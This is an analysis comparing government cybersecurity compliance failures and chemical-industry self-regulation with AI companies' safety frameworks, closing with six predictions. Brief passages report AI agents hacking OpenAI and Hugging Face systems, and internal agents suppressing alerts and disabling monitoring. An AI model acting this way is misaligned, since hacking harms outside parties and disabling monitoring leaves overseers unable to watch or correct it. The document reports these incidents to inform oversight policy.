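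Rising requirements don't explain the failures. Most Australian bodies were below the required level before ASD raised it, and contractors failed to meet requirements that hadn't changed. CISA keeps adding flaws to its list, yet agencies have become faster at fixing them. Strict scoring doesn't explain the failures either. Many Australian bodies were several strategies short, and most large American agencies failed even when scored by their most common level.

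#### Missing a level need not mean being insecure

The evidence on this objection is more mixed. An agency could miss a level because of one unimportant server, or pass and still suffer a breach. The question is whether the missing controls prevent attacks.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reviews 18 studies that compared organisations' security measures with real incidents. The strongest predictors of fewer incidents were a small attack surface, meaning few openings for attackers, and fast patching. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that tightened their system settings were 5.58 times less likely to make an insurance claim. Gandal and colleagues surveyed Israeli firms and found that 80 per cent of firms reported an attack in the previous year, against 42 per cent of those that used six basic controls, which included updating systems, two-factor authentication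 and avoiding unsupported software.

One study of Cyber Essentials, Britain's set of basic security controls, is less useful than it looks. It found that the controls would fully or partly protect against 98.5 per cent of 137 known flaws, but the test used four imaginary companies that always installed updates on time. The flaws were also picked at random, although real attackers choose ones that work.

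The results for multi-factor authentication show why implementation matters. In Microsoft's data, it cut the risk of account takeover by 99 per cent. But in Marsh's data on whole organisations, it had the smallest effect of the 11 controls tested, and organisations that used it were only 1.44 times less likely to make a claim. The review suggests that organisations may apply it inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Baselines should cover how widely a control is applied, because one unprotected login can be enough for an attacker.

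Almost none of these studies can prove cause and effect. For instance, organisations with multi-factor authentication were less likely to pay a ransom after an attack, but multi-factor authentication does not help anyone restore lost files, so these organisations are probably better run in general. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons of security and harm can give spurious results. Banks, for example, invest heavily in security and still suffer many attacks because criminals want what they have.

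A missed maturity level is therefore poor evidence that a particular agency will suffer a breach. But auditors often found organisations weak on patching and secure settings, the measures with the best evidence behind them, so the gaps probably add to risk, though nobody knows by how much.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* concludes that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. It recommends that governments support good practice instead, and cites CISA's list of exploited flaws as a successful example. The example fits this recommendation poorly because the list was also a mandate for federal agencies, which improved more than organisations that were free to ignore it. Support and a mandate seem to work better together.

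### The causes ranked by strength of evidence

Lack of follow-up ranks first because it is the only cause that studies tested by comparison. One study compared organisations with and without an order, and another tracked facilities before and after enforcement. The evidence for shortages of money and staff covers more cases but relies more on organisations' own accounts. Self-assessment ranks low as a cause of failures, although the evidence that it hides them is very strong.

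| Rank | Proposed cause | Effect on the gap | Best evidence for it | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody acts on failure | Causes it | Larger improvement under CISA's order; fewer violations at government facilities after enforcement | The orders also came with smaller tasks and practical help |
| 2 | Too little money and staff | Causes it | British vacancies and cuts; better American results once CISA paid for software | Many cheap measures were missing too |
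| 3 | Legacy IT | Causes part of it | 59% of Australian bodies call it a barrier | British reviewers found basic gaps without counting it |
| 4 | Unclear responsibility | Causes part of it | Confusion among British departments | Contractors and Australian agencies knew their duties and still fell short |
| 5 | Unchecked self-assessment | Hides it and probably prolongs it | Outside checks in three countries found overrated security | American agencies fall short despite yearly evaluations |
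| 6 | All-or-nothing scoring | Exaggerates it | American scores rose while the share rated effective did not | Many Australian bodies were far below the pass mark |
| 7 | Rising standards | Exaggerates it for a time | Australia's fall in 2024 | Contractors failed to meet an unchanged standard |

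## What carries over to AI companies and what does not

Lack of follow-up is the best-supported cause of the government failures, and it affects AI companies at least as much as agencies. The next two causes, too little money and staff and reliance on legacy IT, mostly do not affect AI companies.

### Obstacles that AI companies mostly lack

A large AI company that skips a safeguard can rarely blame a lack of money. California's SB 53 puts its main duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, and Anthropic found that it could provide its ASL-3 safeguards "at reasonable costs". OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its computing costs, but a company that finds this too expensive is choosing to spend its money on something else. Large AI companies can also pay what security specialists ask, whereas British government departments had to fill most of their security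 architect posts with temporary workers.

Legacy IT is also a smaller problem for AI companies, because the systems that train and run the newest models are fairly new. New systems can still have basic faults. In its complaint against OpenAI, California blames the Hugging Face hack partly on a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

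There are also far fewer organisations to reach. Australia has 194 government bodies, but only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, so a regulator could assign a small team to each company.

### Pressures that are as strong or stronger

Self-assessment is at least as common among AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standard outside audit exists. METR's reviews of Anthropic are an exception. Governments can also monitor their own agencies in some ways that they cannot monitor AI companies. ASD's monitoring led it to warn Australian government organisations of possible malicious activity 223 times in a year, according to iTnews' *Government entities not reporting cyber incidents to ASD*. SB 53 does not let California monitor developers'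 systems in a comparable way.

Consequences are harder to compare. A company can lose customers or be sued, which an agency seldom has to fear, but the fines are small. In its suit against OpenAI, California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each proven violation of the unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation by each defendant, the total would be about $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and OpenAI could lose much more if it were ordered to change its practices or surrender profits.

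Competition puts pressure on AI companies that agencies barely feel. A tax office that delays a new system to fix its security does not lose taxpayers to a rival, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers, investors and staff. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson). That is only an allegation, but the pressure is real, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have written their competitors' behaviour into their frameworks as a reason to do less.

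Much of the harm also falls on outsiders. A ransomware attack stops a library from working, which gives its managers a selfish reason to prevent the next one. The July hack compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the company said its customer data and services were unaffected. The agents did, however, get into five datasets belonging to Hugging Face customers (Xinhua). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, objected to the public having to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments.

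Even reputational damage is partly shared among AI companies. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes how a failure of self-regulation often harms a whole industry, through public distrust or new laws. Each company then has a reason to let the others do the expensive work.

Finally, it is harder to tell whether an AI safeguard works. An assessor can try to run a forbidden program on an agency's computer and see whether the system blocks it. No equally simple test shows whether a model will misbehave in a situation that nobody has tried. METR has told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson). In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Research it published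 a month later found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Boone), whereas buying a faster computer does not make an agency's backup system less reliable.

### A standard that the company can change

The largest difference is that AI companies mostly write their own rules, so a company can close its implementation gap by loosening its framework, without adding safeguards.

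A perfect compliance rate would therefore mean less for an AI company than for an agency. To interpret it, an outsider would also have to know how demanding the company's framework was and whether the company had recently weakened it. Comparing frameworks with an external standard, as Stelling and colleagues did, shows how demanding they are, and a public log of changes like Anthropic's shows whether a company has weakened its framework, but neither shows whether the safeguards exist.

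### Three ways to read the government record

On one reading, AI companies will publish policies and only partly carry them out, as agencies and contractors did. Australian agencies, British departments and American defence contractors had different laws, budgets and managers, yet all had serious gaps in basic controls. The contractors matter most because they were private companies with money at stake. AI companies share the conditions that made those gaps easy to ignore, and their own record already looks similar, with a dozen published frameworks, weak public evidence on model security, and several rules that companies loosened before compliance became burdensome.

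Others can argue that AI companies are too rich, too skilled and too closely watched for the comparison to hold. Anthropic had more than 100 security controls in place when it released Claude Opus 4, which few Australian agencies could have managed. Australian agencies that fail remain anonymous, but a watchdog group challenged OpenAI by name within days of a release. Employees resign in public, outside researchers grade the frameworks, and the California Attorney General is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. Many of these companies' leaders also say they believe the dangers are real, while a departmental IT manager would be unlikely to warn the public about unpatched servers.

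A third view is that the design of a requirement matters more than who has to meet it. The same American agencies that mostly failed the logging rule largely succeeded in installing software to detect attacks, so knowing whether AI companies are "like agencies" would not tell us much about whether they will comply. Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers take a similar approach to SB 53. They argue that early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports, will shape how California manages AI risks for years. However, the successful American directives concerned things like email settings, which outsiders can specify exactly and check from a distance, and many AI safeguards cannot be specified or checked that way.

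Evidence from other private industries can help to choose between these views, and the chemical industry is the best-studied case.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical companies launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and by 1990 only 14 per cent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. The industry's trade association required its members to take part in the programme. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own pollution targets. Each company also assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result.

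Responsible Care is much closer to an AI safety framework than the Essential Eight is. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes how it makes managers assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan and train their staff, without prescribing any technology or level of performance. SB 53 likewise requires a company to have a plan and leaves most of the plan's content to the company.

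King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used official reports on 246 toxic chemicals from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. It then estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and type, and measured how far above or below that amount the plant was.

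Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members relative to their part of the industry, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year. This difference is small but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, a stricter test that depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advised caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but were more confident that it had not made them better.

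A comparison of the years before and after 1990 supports the same conclusion. Non-members' yearly reductions in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

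The trade association had threatened to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes but had never expelled one. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### What later studies added

Companies choose whether to join, which weakens any such comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that made companies more likely to join but should not have affected their pollution directly. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline.

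The same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* reports that chemical accidents cost the United States $3 billion to $5 billion a year and that members had fewer of them. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution spreads beyond the site. If so, AI companies should be better at preventing harms to themselves, such as the theft of a valuable model, than harms to strangers.

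King and Lenox had recommended checks by "informed outsiders", and the association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. King later said, citing a federal report, that the study had played a direct part in reforming the programme (Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions.

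Certificates evidently guarantee little by themselves. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China that held certificates for international management standards. How far the companies followed the standards depended on how closely their customers monitored them, what penalties they expected from those customers, and their own abilities.

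The American nuclear power industry had more success, according to research by Joseph Rees that King and Lenox discuss. After the Three Mile Island accident, the companies set up an institute to inspect their own plants. The institute twice gave its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. There were few companies, and regulation limited competition between them. AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, and no AI regulator has a comparable record of stopping companies.

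### When companies follow through

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies' promises to regulate themselves lead to better compliance, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

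The finding about threats is plausible, because a company that volunteers may believe in its promise, while one that signs to avoid a penalty may do only enough to get the regulator to leave it alone. In both cases, the regulator still has to check whether the company does what it promised.

This only partly applies to the AI pledges. Companies made them voluntarily, which should help, but governments provided almost none of the close surveillance. SB 53 adds a threat of penalties but no routine inspections. The comparison is imperfect, because inspectors in the 1990s had pollution limits to enforce, while SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own statements. In the Clean Water Act research, private facilities showed no significant improvement after enforcement actions, which is also a reason not to rely on penalties alone.

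These studies count most against the view that wealth and public attention will be enough to make companies keep their safety commitments. The chemical industry included some of the richest and best-known firms in America, its companies had to publish their emissions, and King and Lenox called it one of the country's most measured industries. Joining its voluntary program still didn't make companies cleaner than their competitors.

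The studies give more support to the design view, but with a large qualification. Outside certification was a sensible design, yet it had no discernible effect on emissions. Outside checks seem to work only when someone will act on the results. Where nobody will, it is safer to expect partial implementation.

### Why 22 per cent is not a probability

If the self-assessments are accurate, a body picked at random from the Australian survey responses has a 22 per cent chance of having implemented the Essential Eight. That figure is not the probability that an AI company will keep its promises, because AI companies are not part of the surveyed group and have not promised to implement the Essential Eight.

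The number also depends heavily on how strict the standard is. It fell by two-fifths in 2024, largely because ASD had tightened the controls, so the drop doesn't show that institutions in general had become that much less reliable.

Other parts of the record would give completely different forecasts for AI, from pessimistic to optimistic. None of the ten research contractors that the American inspector general reviewed was compliant, while about 60 per cent of all American agencies had effective programmes, and agencies completed up to 99 per cent of the work on individual email and web settings. The record is more useful for predicting which kinds of promise companies will keep and under what conditions.

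### Six predictions

The predictions in the table run to the end of 2028. Their thresholds are judgement calls, but fixing them now makes a failure harder to explain away later.

| Prediction | AI evidence so far | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Publication will outrun practice | Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, but 11 of 16 showed no public evidence of securing model weights at the end of 2024. Against the prediction, Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards in place on time | Reviewers who can inspect the evidence find all the required safeguards in place at most companies they examine |
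| Outside checks will lower self-reported results | METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low, but found its argument inadequate and thought its models might have crossed a threshold | In most reviews, outsiders confirm both the company's rating and its reasons |
| Companies will loosen hard requirements shortly before they become costly | Anthropic narrowed a security rule eight days before a release; Anthropic and OpenAI both loosened safeguards before a model triggered the old rule | Companies halt releases or training under an unchanged rule more often than they loosen such rules |
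| Companies will mostly meet exact duties that outsiders can see | Labelling of AI content was the best-kept White House promise; Google's model card and xAI's framework were late | More than a fifth of new models covered by SB 53 appear without the report it requires |
| Regular outside access will improve practice more than occasional fines | Too early to tell: Anthropic announced METR's closer access in October 2026, and no court has imposed a fine under SB 53 | Companies with regular outside reviewers fix no more of their known weaknesses than companies that have only paid fines |
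| Victims, employees and investigators will reveal more about serious failures than companies' routine reports | Hugging Face told OpenAI about the July hack; California alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents publicly and more than 80 to investigators. Against the prediction, Anthropic has published its own lapses | Most important facts about serious failures first appear in companies' scheduled reports |

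The prediction about outside checks has weaker support than it may seem to. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but did not change the overall rating, so a strict reader could count its reviews as half a success for the company. Companies that invite reviewers are also probably more confident than those that refuse. Voluntary reviews that mostly confirm what companies say would be some evidence against the prediction, but compulsory reviews with the same result would be much stronger.

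Companies have already loosened rules several times before they became costly to follow, so one more example would add little. Outsiders would learn much more if a company stopped a profitable release because its old, unchanged framework required it. Some revisions are justified, though, and replacing a bad test with a better one shouldn't count as loosening a rule, even if the timing is convenient.

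The figures of 27 and 80 incidents come from one side of a lawsuit, and the parties may disagree about what counts as an incident. Some incidents may have been too minor to publish. But if the larger number is roughly right, people who relied on OpenAI's public disclosures knew of about a third of the incidents.

The three readings of the government record differ most on the first two predictions. If AI companies are too capable and too closely watched to repeat the agencies' failures, reviewers should find the promised safeguards in place and mostly agree with the companies' ratings. The design view depends more on exact duties and regular access. It would be seriously weakened if companies ignored even simple publication rules, or if years of close review changed nothing.

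Some of this evidence should arrive soon. Anthropic's next risk report is due by February 2027 under its policy. California's overview of incidents, due on 1 January, will help less because it is anonymised, so readers will not be able to compare what a company told the state with what it told the public.
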